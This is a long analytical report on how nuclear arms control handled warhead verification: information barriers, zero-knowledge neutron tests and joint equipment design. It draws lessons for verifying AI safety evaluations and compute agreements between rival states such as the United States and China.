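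Templates can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show whether material is missing, but if the reference item is a fake, every matching fake will pass. The usual proposal is to take the reference from a deployed weapon that the inspector chooses at random, since a state is unlikely to fill its missiles with dummies. Inspectors then have to keep track of that weapon. According to a 1997 study for the US Department of Energy, it is very difficult to establish that an item arriving for dismantlement is a real warhead, and inspectors might have to follow it from the military storage site.

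### The Black Sea, 1989

The first foreign scientists to measure an operational warhead used no information barrier. In July 1989 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, partners in the earlier seismic project in Kazakhstan, brought a small American team aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, which carried one nuclear-armed cruise missile for the measurement. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty to limit such missiles at sea, while the United States, which had more of them, argued that nobody could verify the limit.

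The Americans placed their own high-resolution detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, outside the launch tube, and ran it for about 20 minutes. They kept the complete gamma-ray spectrum, which showed the presence of weapons uranium and plutonium. According to Cliff and colleagues, most analysts agree that the spectrum revealed neither the yield nor any sensitive design information. But the Americans could also infer from it that some of the uranium had come from reprocessed reactor fuel. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, suggested that the hosts allowed only one reading because several readings at different distances could have exposed the design.

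Soviet scientists tried to detect the warhead from further away. An array of detectors on a passing ship failed to do so. A helicopter system, flown past at 30 and 80 metres, found a neutron source on the cruiser and located the part of the ship that held it, but could not identify the type of warhead. Inspectors would therefore have had to board the cruiser to learn much about the warhead.

The measurements did not lead to inspections. Cochran (1989) complained that the United States had agreed in December 1987 to joint experiments on these missiles but had since done nothing, and had opposed the one in the Black Sea. The US Navy did not want to reveal which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. In the end, the two countries promised only to deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea and to declare their plans each year.

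### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more weapons plutonium than they wanted. In September 1996 they began the Trilateral Initiative with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes around the world. The aim was to place surplus material under permanent IAEA monitoring so that it could not return to weapons. Some of this material still had secret shapes and compositions, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) barred the two states from letting the agency's inspectors learn how to make a weapon.

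The working group for the best-known information barrier project considered how ambitious to be. Accepting only material that no longer had secret properties would have meant long and expensive delays while the owners converted the rest. Confirming that items were real warheads, or following warheads from the moment they left their missiles, seemed to pose too great a security and proliferation risk. The group chose a middle option. Inspectors would check material that still had secret properties, but would not try to establish that it came from a warhead, which is what a disarmament inspector would most want to know.

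Even this limited task required a barrier. The experts found that every available method of measuring plutonium could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They agreed on three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a mix of isotopes typical of weapons material, and a plutonium mass above a minimum set for each facility.

The partners demonstrated an early system to a joint audience in June 1999. A fuller version, called AVNG, was not demonstrated until 2009, seven years after the Initiative had ended. Smith, in *AVNG*, a bibliography from Los Alamos National Laboratory, records that all three parties took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built and demonstrated it.

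The Initiative closed in 2002, after nearly 200 meetings. Its working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying such material. Cliff and colleagues attribute the closure to other causes. The United States wanted to submit whole weapon components, while Russia wanted to melt its components into balls first, so the two programmes were not aligned. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get Moscow's approval to negotiate an agreement. New governments in both countries had other priorities, and a separate plutonium agreement in 2000 drew political attention away from the Initiative.

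The working group's verdict was somewhat generous, because the group had not settled how an inspector could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment, or what would happen to the remaining items if one failed. The main report and its technical annexes were still confidential when Cliff and colleagues wrote, so outsiders could not check how much progress the engineers had made.

### The Los Alamos demonstration, 2000

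While the three-party talks continued, the United States demonstrated an information barrier on a real weapon component to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes the event, at which American equipment tested six attributes of plutonium: its presence, isotopic ratio, mass, age and symmetry, and the absence of oxide.

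The operators began with the equipment in open mode, which let the visitors see what it was doing. They measured two unclassified samples whose properties everyone knew, a stack of plutonium plates and a quantity of plutonium oxide. Both differed from a weapon component in obvious ways, so a working machine had to report that they failed on some attributes. The operators then switched to secure mode and measured the secret component, and the visitors saw only the results for each attribute. The Russians then chose one of the known samples, the oxide, for a second measurement in secure mode, which tested whether the machine gave the same results with its workings hidden. Finally, the Americans showed that the system shut itself down if someone tried to breach the barrier, and invited the visitors to examine the equipment.

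The component passed, and the Americans released no classified information. This was a stronger test than a laboratory trial with harmless substitutes, because the host put something it wanted to protect at risk while officials from its main rival watched. But both the equipment and the component were American, and the Russians saw the machine only during a short visit. The organisers hoped to convince them that an inspecting party *could* fully authenticate such a system, which is a smaller achievement than having a Russian team do it. According to the demonstration's own description, the technology still needed full development.

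### Who trusts the machine

An information barrier requires both sides to trust the machine that measures the warhead. Before the inspection, the host has to satisfy itself that the machine will not leak secrets, a process called certification. The inspector has to satisfy itself that the machine works as designed and that the result comes from a genuine measurement, which is called authentication. Either side can usually get the assurance it needs by controlling the machine, but that gives the other side more to fear.

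If the host builds the equipment, it can be confident that no hidden memory or transmitter is recording its secrets, but the inspector may suspect a hidden switch that turns the light green for any object the host chooses. If the inspector builds it, the host may worry about hidden recording, while the inspector can be confident that there is no such switch. Letting the other side examine the equipment does not fully solve the problem, because whoever has it last could alter it. The equipment will probably stay in the host's facility between inspections, since the weapons are there, and this gives the host time to tamper with it.

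The obvious ways to check the measuring equipment could expose the secrets the host is protecting. An inspector would like to open the equipment straight after it has measured a warhead, when tampering would matter most, but it may then contain secret data. The inspector would also like to test it on a real warhead with known properties, but the host cannot disclose those properties. The two sides therefore have to use unclassified samples, which may be unlike the objects they want to check. MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, notes that a protective shell that always stays closed is hard to authenticate. For this reason, designers gave their systems an open mode and added a circuit to ensure that no classified data were present when the doors opened, although both sides then had to trust that circuit too.

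Modern electronics make information barriers harder to verify. An ordinary processor may contain millions of components about 50 billionths of a metre across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Kowitt and colleagues conclude that current inspection techniques cannot confirm that a processor contains no undeclared circuits. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, observe that several teams had built prototypes but struggled to show that these contained no hidden switches or unintended channels for information. They write that no viable and widely accepted system had emerged after almost thirty years of work.

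The Trilateral Initiative's working group considered two partial remedies. The IAEA could build the equipment and let the states review it, but a review might take 18 months. Alternatively, the states could build several copies, and the IAEA would take some away to examine and seal the rest for use. The group preferred the second option. A host that rigged every copy would risk discovery in the agency's laboratory, and rigging only a few would not guarantee that a rigged copy was left for use. The host also never has to let a machine that has measured a secret object leave the site.

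### Joint design by Britain and Norway

The two sides can also reduce suspicion by building the machine together, because each sees every choice as the other makes it. Luke's *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* treats the Russian-built prototype as an example, with a design that had to satisfy two parties whose relationship could become adversarial. Britain and Norway took joint design further from 2007 through the UK–Norway Initiative, which Hoibraten (2011) describes as the first collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state on verifying warhead dismantlement.

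Norway's involvement mattered because states without nuclear weapons also have an interest in confirming disarmament, and they have less experience interpreting readings. It also meant that the partners had to keep all design information out of the project, because the NPT forbids Britain to help Norway acquire nuclear weapons and forbids Norway to seek such help.

In exercises in 2008 and 2009, Norway played Torland, a fictional state with nuclear weapons, and Britain played Luvania, a fictional state without them. Luvania's inspectors first visited to get to know the site, and a year later they monitored the dismantlement of an imaginary "Odin class" weapon. The object they tracked contained cobalt-60, a common radioactive source (UK government, 2012). In 2010 the countries swapped roles, and Britain hosted a visit as Torland. This exercise focused more on how safety and security rules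 affect an inspection.

Alongside the exercises, the partners developed hardware and software for an information barrier. Mykkeltveit (2012) describes the aim as a simple, robust device that would compare measurements with fixed criteria and return only pass or fail. The designers planned for authentication from the start, whereas earlier teams often had to consider it after building a working system.

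The project gave people from a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear state practice in negotiating access, and the partners were still working on barriers and on confidence in verification when they reported to the NPT conference in 2015. But the exercises measured a cobalt source, which contains no secret information, so they could not show whether a weapons laboratory would let the jointly built device measure a warhead. Britain and Norway are also allies, so they had little reason to fear that the other would sabotage the equipment, which is the central fear in a project between rivals. VERTIC was the project's independent observer, so its history of the project is well informed about the exercises but is not a detached account.

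### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

A hidden circuit can't leak secret data that never enter the machine. In 2012, Glaser and colleagues at Princeton proposed inspecting warheads in a way that keeps the secret data out. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers had developed to show that a mathematical statement is true without revealing anything else. The group wanted a physical version for comparing a warhead with a trusted template.

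"A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification" uses marbles to explain zero-knowledge proofs. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to convince Bob of this without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She fills both buckets of each pair with the same large number of marbles, which she picks at random and keeps to herself.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If both buckets match in all nine, he can be fairly confident about the tenth pair, whose number he still does not know.
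3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags. The totals reveal almost nothing about the bags, because a large unknown number hides their contents.

For a warhead, the marbles are replaced by neutrons, which pass through the object and strike an array of detectors. The group published simulations of such a system in 2014. *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a report on this work, says the system has an advantage over an ordinary barrier because it never measures sensitive information, so nobody has to hide it.

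The first laboratory test followed two years later, in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016). The detectors had no electronics. Each was a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which became visible bubbles when neutrons passed through. The host privately "preloads" the tubes with bubbles, putting more where the reference item would let fewer neutrons through. When the inspector then exposes the tubes behind an identical item, every tube reaches the same total, about 1,200 bubbles in this test. The inspector would see that same total with no object present, so it reveals nothing about the item.

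A dishonest host could preload the tubes to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of tubes goes with the reference item and which with each item under inspection. Philippe and colleagues calculate the host's best chance of escaping detection. Let n be the number of items, including one genuine reference, and β the chance that a mismatched pair passes by accident. A host whose other items are all fakes then gets away with it with a probability of at most

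1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

The first term is the chance that the inspector puts the one honest set of tubes behind the reference. With ten items and β at 10 per cent, the result is 19 per cent. Repeating the test once with a new random assignment would reduce this to about 4 per cent.

In the experiment, the "warheads" were patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a cover. The team used seven tubes to test one genuine copy and four fakes. The genuine copy gave a flat result with no more scatter than chance would produce. The test detected three of the fakes beyond reasonable doubt. In these, the team had reversed the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one. The fourth fake, which had an aluminium cube where the reference had steel, produced a deviation that a genuine copy would show by chance about once in 77 tests, and the team recommended stricter criteria or repeated testing for differences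 that small.

This experiment established the principle on simple objects, at one angle and one neutron energy, without nuclear material. The method protects the secret only if the host prepares the tubes properly. If an item and its tubes do not match, the bubbles show the difference and reveal something about the object to the inspector. This deters cheating, but an honest mistake by the host would also reveal information. The inspector also still needs a genuine reference warhead, which no measurement of this kind can provide.

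Real equipment can only approach the ideal of "zero knowledge", so governments need a way to compare designs. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* proposes measuring privacy by how much an inspector learns during the procedure. This measurement depends on which details the host most wants to protect and on what the inspector already knew. A host can only guess at a rival's prior knowledge, so two careful governments could disagree about whether the same machine reveals too much.

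### Fewer and older parts

Other researchers have kept the barrier and tried to make it simple enough for both sides to inspect. Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from the era of the first home computers. It has only about 4,200 transistors, with features large enough to examine. Its age also helps, because nobody designing a chip decades ago would have had a reason to plant a back door for use in warhead inspections.

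In 2026 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented an inspection device with no digital electronics. It sends neutrons through an object and distinguishes their energies by arrival time, because slower, lower-energy neutrons arrive later. Each type of uranium absorbs neutrons strongly at particular energies. The circuit counts neutrons only in time windows that both sides have agreed on, and discards every other signal before anything can record it. A row of lights displays the count. The host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam to mask the object's own effect on the count.

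The circuit has about 500 common parts, such as resistors and transistors, that a technician can X-ray, test or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. In the demonstration, highly enriched uranium stood in for the genuine item and depleted uranium for a hoax. The ratio of counts in two windows was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium. The gap was about six times the statistical uncertainty, and repeated measurements of the enriched uranium agreed.

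Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how a host would certify the device, or how an inspector would authenticate the detector, cables, power supply and neutron generator around the circuit. Somebody could still substitute a malicious part in the factory or in transit. The neutron generator was unstable on some days, and the main result comes from two days when it was stable. The team tested thin pieces of uranium, which are much simpler than a weapon, and has not yet tested the device on a hoax with the right material in the wrong shape.

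Kowitt and colleagues also describe a way to select equipment at random. The inspector supplies n copies, the host takes apart all but two, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. This is the chance that, if two copies were rigged, they are the two that remain. A single rigged copy among ten would remain one time in five, so the scheme gives its full protection only if cheating requires both remaining copies to be rigged.

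AI evaluations cannot use the simplest of these remedies, because a frontier model runs on large numbers of advanced chips, each with billions of transistors, and could not run on a vintage processor or 500 hand-checked parts. Secure enclaves, the digital counterpart of an information barrier, therefore rely on the kind of complex hardware that warhead inspectors have been trying to avoid. Random selection and joint design can still be used in principle, because neither requires simple hardware.

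### Prototypes without a treaty

According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state, so no treaty in force has ever relied on an information barrier to authenticate a warhead. Research continues in several countries. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on the American physical methods and adds a zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning. The study is a modest sign that Chinese weapons-related institutes take the idea seriously, though it is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

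*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking declared warheads without disclosing their location or status. A state uses cryptographic fingerprints to commit to its records and later proves that the records comply with the treaty. The software includes a Russian fingerprinting standard and combines different methods so that neither side has to rely entirely on the other's cryptography. It can hold a state to its declaration, but it cannot verify whether the object in a container is a warhead.

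Specialists disagree about why no information barrier has entered service. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, fear of leaks has prevented practical warhead authentication for more than fifty years. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on lessons for AI written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) accepts that technology has limited nuclear verification but considers domestic and international politics the main obstacle.

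The individual projects mostly support Panda. The Black Sea measurements worked, but Washington dropped the subject because it did not want the limit they would have verified. The Trilateral Initiative lost its political backing while its engineers were still making progress. In the American Physical Society article *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Robert Goldston, one of the inventors of the zero-knowledge check, described the pace of his field in 2015 as "Wait and Hurry Up", reversing the army saying "Hurry Up and Wait". According to the article, there had been little progress since 2014 and not much need for any.

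Yet political will would not have been enough, because the authentication problem was still unsolved each time political efforts failed. Several prototypes are promising, but two rival states have never both examined and accepted one, then used it on a real weapon. Fear of leaks is also partly political, since officials have to decide how much risk to accept, and they have had little reason to accept any without a treaty on offer.

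These projects took so long that work started only once an agreement is near may not finish in time. Thirteen years passed between the launch of the Trilateral Initiative and the demonstration of its Russian-built prototype, which was meant to check three properties of a single metal.

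## Theory and expert reviews of verification between rivals

Specialists disagree about whether politics or fear of leaks did more to keep inspectors away from nuclear warheads. Coe and Vaynman (2019) connect the two explanations in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Their theory is that states seldom limit their weapons because the inspections that would prove compliance would also help an enemy attack. AI researchers have taken up this idea, and several groups have reviewed methods that might get around the problem. Their work consists of models, readings of history and expert judgement. None of it tests a method between rival states, so it is better evidence about which obstacles to expect than about whether anyone can overcome them.

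### Too little access or too much

Arms races are wasteful because two rivals could in principle keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and save the difference. The usual explanation for why they don't agree to do this is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse to remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

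An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and model it with two states, a host that might arm itself and an inspector that might monitor the host. Under a deal, the host promises not to arm, and the inspector offers it better terms in their other disputes. Those terms end if the inspector catches the host cheating.

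Let τ be the probability that the inspector detects an attempt to arm. The host will keep its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the probability that an attempt to arm succeeds, G is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than under punishment, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is a number below one that discounts the future. The left-hand side is what the host risks. S is the benefit the deal creates, which is the most the inspector can offer as a reward. The host loses S if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious, or if the attempt fails and the inspector detects the attempt. The lowest τ that satisfies the condition is the transparency requirement.

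The security requirement sets an upper limit on τ. With enough access, the inspector may learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own weapons, than keep to the deal. In the model, a deal is safe only if what the inspector could gain by exploiting its knowledge, plus what the host could gain by shutting the inspectors out and arming, does not exceed the total the states have to divide.

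The requirements can clash, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an attempt to arm succeeds one time in ten and costs 1, the new weapons would be worth 100 to the host, the deal creates a benefit of 20, and neither side discounts the future. The inspector then has to detect at least 39 per cent of attempts. If access good enough to detect more than 50 per cent would make an attack worthwhile, any level between 39 and 50 per cent supports a deal. If the weapons are instead worth 150, the inspector has to detect at least 67 per cent of attempts, and no level of access is both convincing and safe. In the full model, more valuable weapons also lower the safe limit, so the gap is even wider.

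If inspections revealed only whether the host was arming, the upper limit would disappear. Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could then always find a deal, however tempting the weapons were. This result is the theoretical case for information barriers, and for testing AI models without exposing their weights. Coe and Vaynman also extend the model to two states that can both arm, as the United States and China can, and reach the same main results.

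### How well the theory fits the record

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that concealed his weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as evidence of guilt. A state that refuses to open an AI laboratory might likewise be protecting only legitimate secrets.

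Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. A state facing inspection may therefore want to hide its weaknesses as much as its strengths.

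The most useful case for AI is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later limited the most intrusive inspections to a single missile factory. They also adopted a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments accepted this system knowing that it could miss some violations.

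The theory explains these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was by what officials believed at the time, and such beliefs can change for political reasons. The Soviet leadership, for example, dropped its objections to missile inspections largely because it concluded that its generals were protecting their own bureaucracy. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts political willingness first, because discussing how to enforce a deal is useless if the two sides do not want one.

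Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice. The figure is consistent with either explanation, since some of these agreements may cover weapons that each side can watch from outside, as Coe and Vaynman would expect, and others may be weak.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, argues that each government based its number on how much uncertainty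 it was willing to accept, not on seismology.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose seismologists could not explain 70 tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 4 per cent chance of reaching the site of one secret test, and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better, but such arithmetic gives no reason to call seven inspections adequate and three inadequate. A government must also decide how much a single secret test would matter and how much the risk of discovery would deter a cheat.

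The two sides disagreed on other points, including how inspections would work. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians can use a real technical doubt. A state can muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed favourable rock and flawless construction, and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to hide and what a state would lose if caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but the evidence did not determine how much risk of evasion was acceptable.

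Two governments negotiating an AI agreement could likewise agree that an inspection method had a one-in-ten chance of missing a false test result and still disagree about whether that was good enough. A government that opposed any limit could call the method inadequate without misstating the facts.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. His example is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain amount of computing power. A host that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the inspector less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the host's fear of spying.

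AI tools could speed up this cycle. They would help an inspector find undeclared training runs, but the inspector could also use them to infer the host's plans by combining harmless-looking reports with satellite images, power use and hiring records. The host would have to consider what analysts could learn from the data now and what future AI systems might extract from stored copies.

Daley writes about training runs, but safety evaluations would carry a similar risk. One certified "yes" or "no" reveals little, but a state that collected certified scores on the same cyberattack tasks for two years could chart how quickly its rival's models were improving. Protecting the weights would not prevent this, because the information would come from the results.

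Daley proposes that monitoring systems let the host confirm what they collected, kept and passed on. He also wants the two sides to test disputed evasion methods together before their negotiating positions harden. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so he recommends short rounds of testing that the two sides could revise.

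The cycle is plausible, but Daley does not measure it, and it is not inevitable. In the missile negotiations of the 1980s, a better sensor let the two sides settle for less access. Verification was easier in that case because the negotiators were dealing with a physical object whose type stayed fixed, whereas AI developers may change their methods within months of an agreement.

Panda and McKeon, who have worked on nuclear weapons policy, warn that writers on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA inspects individual countries to check that their civilian nuclear material stays civilian. Arms control verification takes place between states, which negotiate a separate procedure for each agreement. Joint AI evaluations would be arms control verification, so a proposal for an "IAEA for AI" would not by itself settle what American inspectors could do in a Chinese laboratory.

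They value verification partly because uncertainty about a rival pushes governments to plan for the worst case. They also consider definitions and practical details tedious but critical. They advise experts to start technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely, and the slow work on warhead prototypes supports this advice. For AI evaluations, the two sides would have to define, for example, a "most capable model" and an "attempt" at a task before equipment could check either.

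### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Researchers have for some time compared AI verification with nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three types of nuclear agreement to judge whether verification problems would make AI treaties infeasible. Panda is more sceptical of the comparison and wrote a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Chris LaRoche on its problems, though he still thinks it offers useful guidance in some areas, including verification. Daley accepts the comparison as a source of methods but not as a guide to strategy.

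Unlike weapons, software is easy to copy. A state that destroys a missile needs a factory to replace it, but a developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Leaks are also more damaging, because a spy who copies the weights needs only enough chips to run them, whereas a spy who learns a warhead's design still needs nuclear material and the means to build the weapon. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, verifying AI requires more transparency than verifying weapons, but the level of access that is safe is lower.

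The usual proposal is to track hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for AI chips because they have fewer uses than electricity and take up more space than data or algorithms. Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. But chip accounting can miss small-scale use, and they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous without running at scale. They also expect violations to become easier as chips and algorithms improve. In their view, verification cannot hold back a given capability forever, but it could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences.

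AI also has many legitimate uses. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing wrongly treat AI as a class of weapon that an agreement could count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and the rivalry as a contest over computing power, chip factories and talent. This objection is strongest against limits on the amount of AI, since an agreement to evaluate dangerous abilities would not have to count or cap anything.

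The mixture of uses would still make inspection harder. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for arms control. Daley borrows their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from civilian life, while the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large AI data centre is visible like a silo but has varied uses like a fermenter, since the same chips may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

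Private companies develop most of the models that would be evaluated. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. Governments would have to bind these companies through national law. But private ownership could also help verification. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian-run sites that play no part in national security. This advantage shrinks as AI companies take on military and intelligence work.

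The most serious objection is that a lead in AI might prove decisive. Some nuclear agreements depended on each side being able to destroy the other, whatever the other did. Daley argues that a state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, and that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. The trailing state may have its own motives. The National Institute for Public Policy believes that China is behind in both models and chips and would gain by slowing everyone else down.

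In Coe and Vaynman's model, the host can do better under a deal even if a weapon would be decisive, provided that monitoring is good enough and does not endanger the host. But Coe and Vaynman assume that little arming happens between rounds of monitoring, which would not hold if a state could gain a decisive lead before its rival could react.

Other replies depend on how governments see the danger. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries do not need trust, only enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Baker and colleagues add that shared, extreme risks can push rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Neither argument would persuade a government that feared losing the race more than it feared the technology. Daley thinks an agreement is most plausible while neither side can be sure a lead would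 last.

### What the reviews conclude about evaluations

Expert reviews examine whether any method could give an inspector enough evidence without revealing too much sensitive information. They agree that the host's own assurances are insufficient. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, notes that American, Chinese and European oversight arrangements include self-reporting, but that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

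Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examine evaluations most closely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, considers several possible agreements and makes pessimistic assumptions so that any favourable conclusion will be more robust. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask what research a state could share with a rival without helping it build dangerous systems. The most recent review, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues, appeared on 24 November 2026 and has both Chinese and Western authors.

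| Review | Method | Main assumptions | Estimated readiness | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Literature review and discussions with experts | Strong political will; states with ample resources try to cheat | Proof that the tested model is the one in use: medium feasibility, one to four years from 2024 | Whether existing chips can withstand a state |
| Baker and colleagues | Literature review, 18 interviews and a search for ways to defeat each method | Rules cover work that uses thousands of chips for months | Methods based on people soon; technical ones after substantial research | Whether anyone can secure the equipment, and whether staff would reveal cheating |
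| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Analysis of several possible agreements | Pessimistic about technology and politics | Rules on AI in data centres: a few years, with serious effort | Whether states will pay for the infrastructure |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Comparison of research areas by risk | Joint research can itself spread secrets or dangerous abilities | No date; they see verification as a promising subject for joint research | Leaks through the cooperation itself |
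| Shih and colleagues | Lessons from past cooperation and a review of three approaches | Both countries have safety commitments to check | Varies by method | Whether officials and companies in both countries will accept the arrangements |

Scher and Thiergart are the most optimistic about running a test in secret. Both sides would approve the evaluation program in advance and run it in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading its contents. The chip would sign a fingerprint of the code and the weights. The inspector could compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use, without seeing either model. Scher and Thiergart call such methods "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations".

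The word "basic" is an important limit, because an enclave suits a fixed set of questions that a program can score. Thorough evaluators may also want to retrain the model or examine its internal signals, and the two sides would then have to agree on much more code and on what the evaluator could see. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors do this work in a data centre that both sides trust, or giving it to a jointly built AI evaluator. But the inspectors would again have access to secrets, and nobody can yet guarantee that the AI evaluator would be competent and hard to corrupt.

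Baker and colleagues give evaluations a smaller place in a larger system, which also has to check the rest of a declaration and look for undeclared models. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
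- national intelligence work.

In principle, each layer could check every part of a declaration, so one could catch what another missed. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, six layers together would expose it 98 per cent of the time. But Baker and colleagues expect that the three technical layers will be possible to evade until research makes substantial progress. With the same independent chances, the other three would expose a violation 88 per cent of the time, but they are not fully independent, because a small, loyal group of conspirators could defeat them all.

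Baker and colleagues count the people named as contributors to several models to show how many might know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These figures are more relevant to hiding a whole model than to faking one evaluation, because only a few people might know which version the host had tested. There will be fewer potential witnesses if AI takes over more of the work.

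The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's review concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. It lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges, along with the difficulty of proving a negative, such as that a state has no undeclared model. Its favourable estimate of a few years applies to rules on AI in data centres in general, so evaluators may still not know how to measure the dangers by then.

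Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. These categories broadly match the other reviews' division between checks by people and institutions, technical evidence about a computation, and control of the chips and data centres. Shih and colleagues do not call any combination ready, and say that a mutually acceptable arrangement will need further research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

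### Where the reviews disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about hardware. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips might be good enough but warn that irreparable flaws could delay secure evaluations by several years. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, because an enclave relies on the same chip to run the model and to authenticate it, and chipmakers have strong reasons to favour speed over security. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider running evaluations on separate machines that the inspector supplies and guards, while the host controls what information leaves the room.

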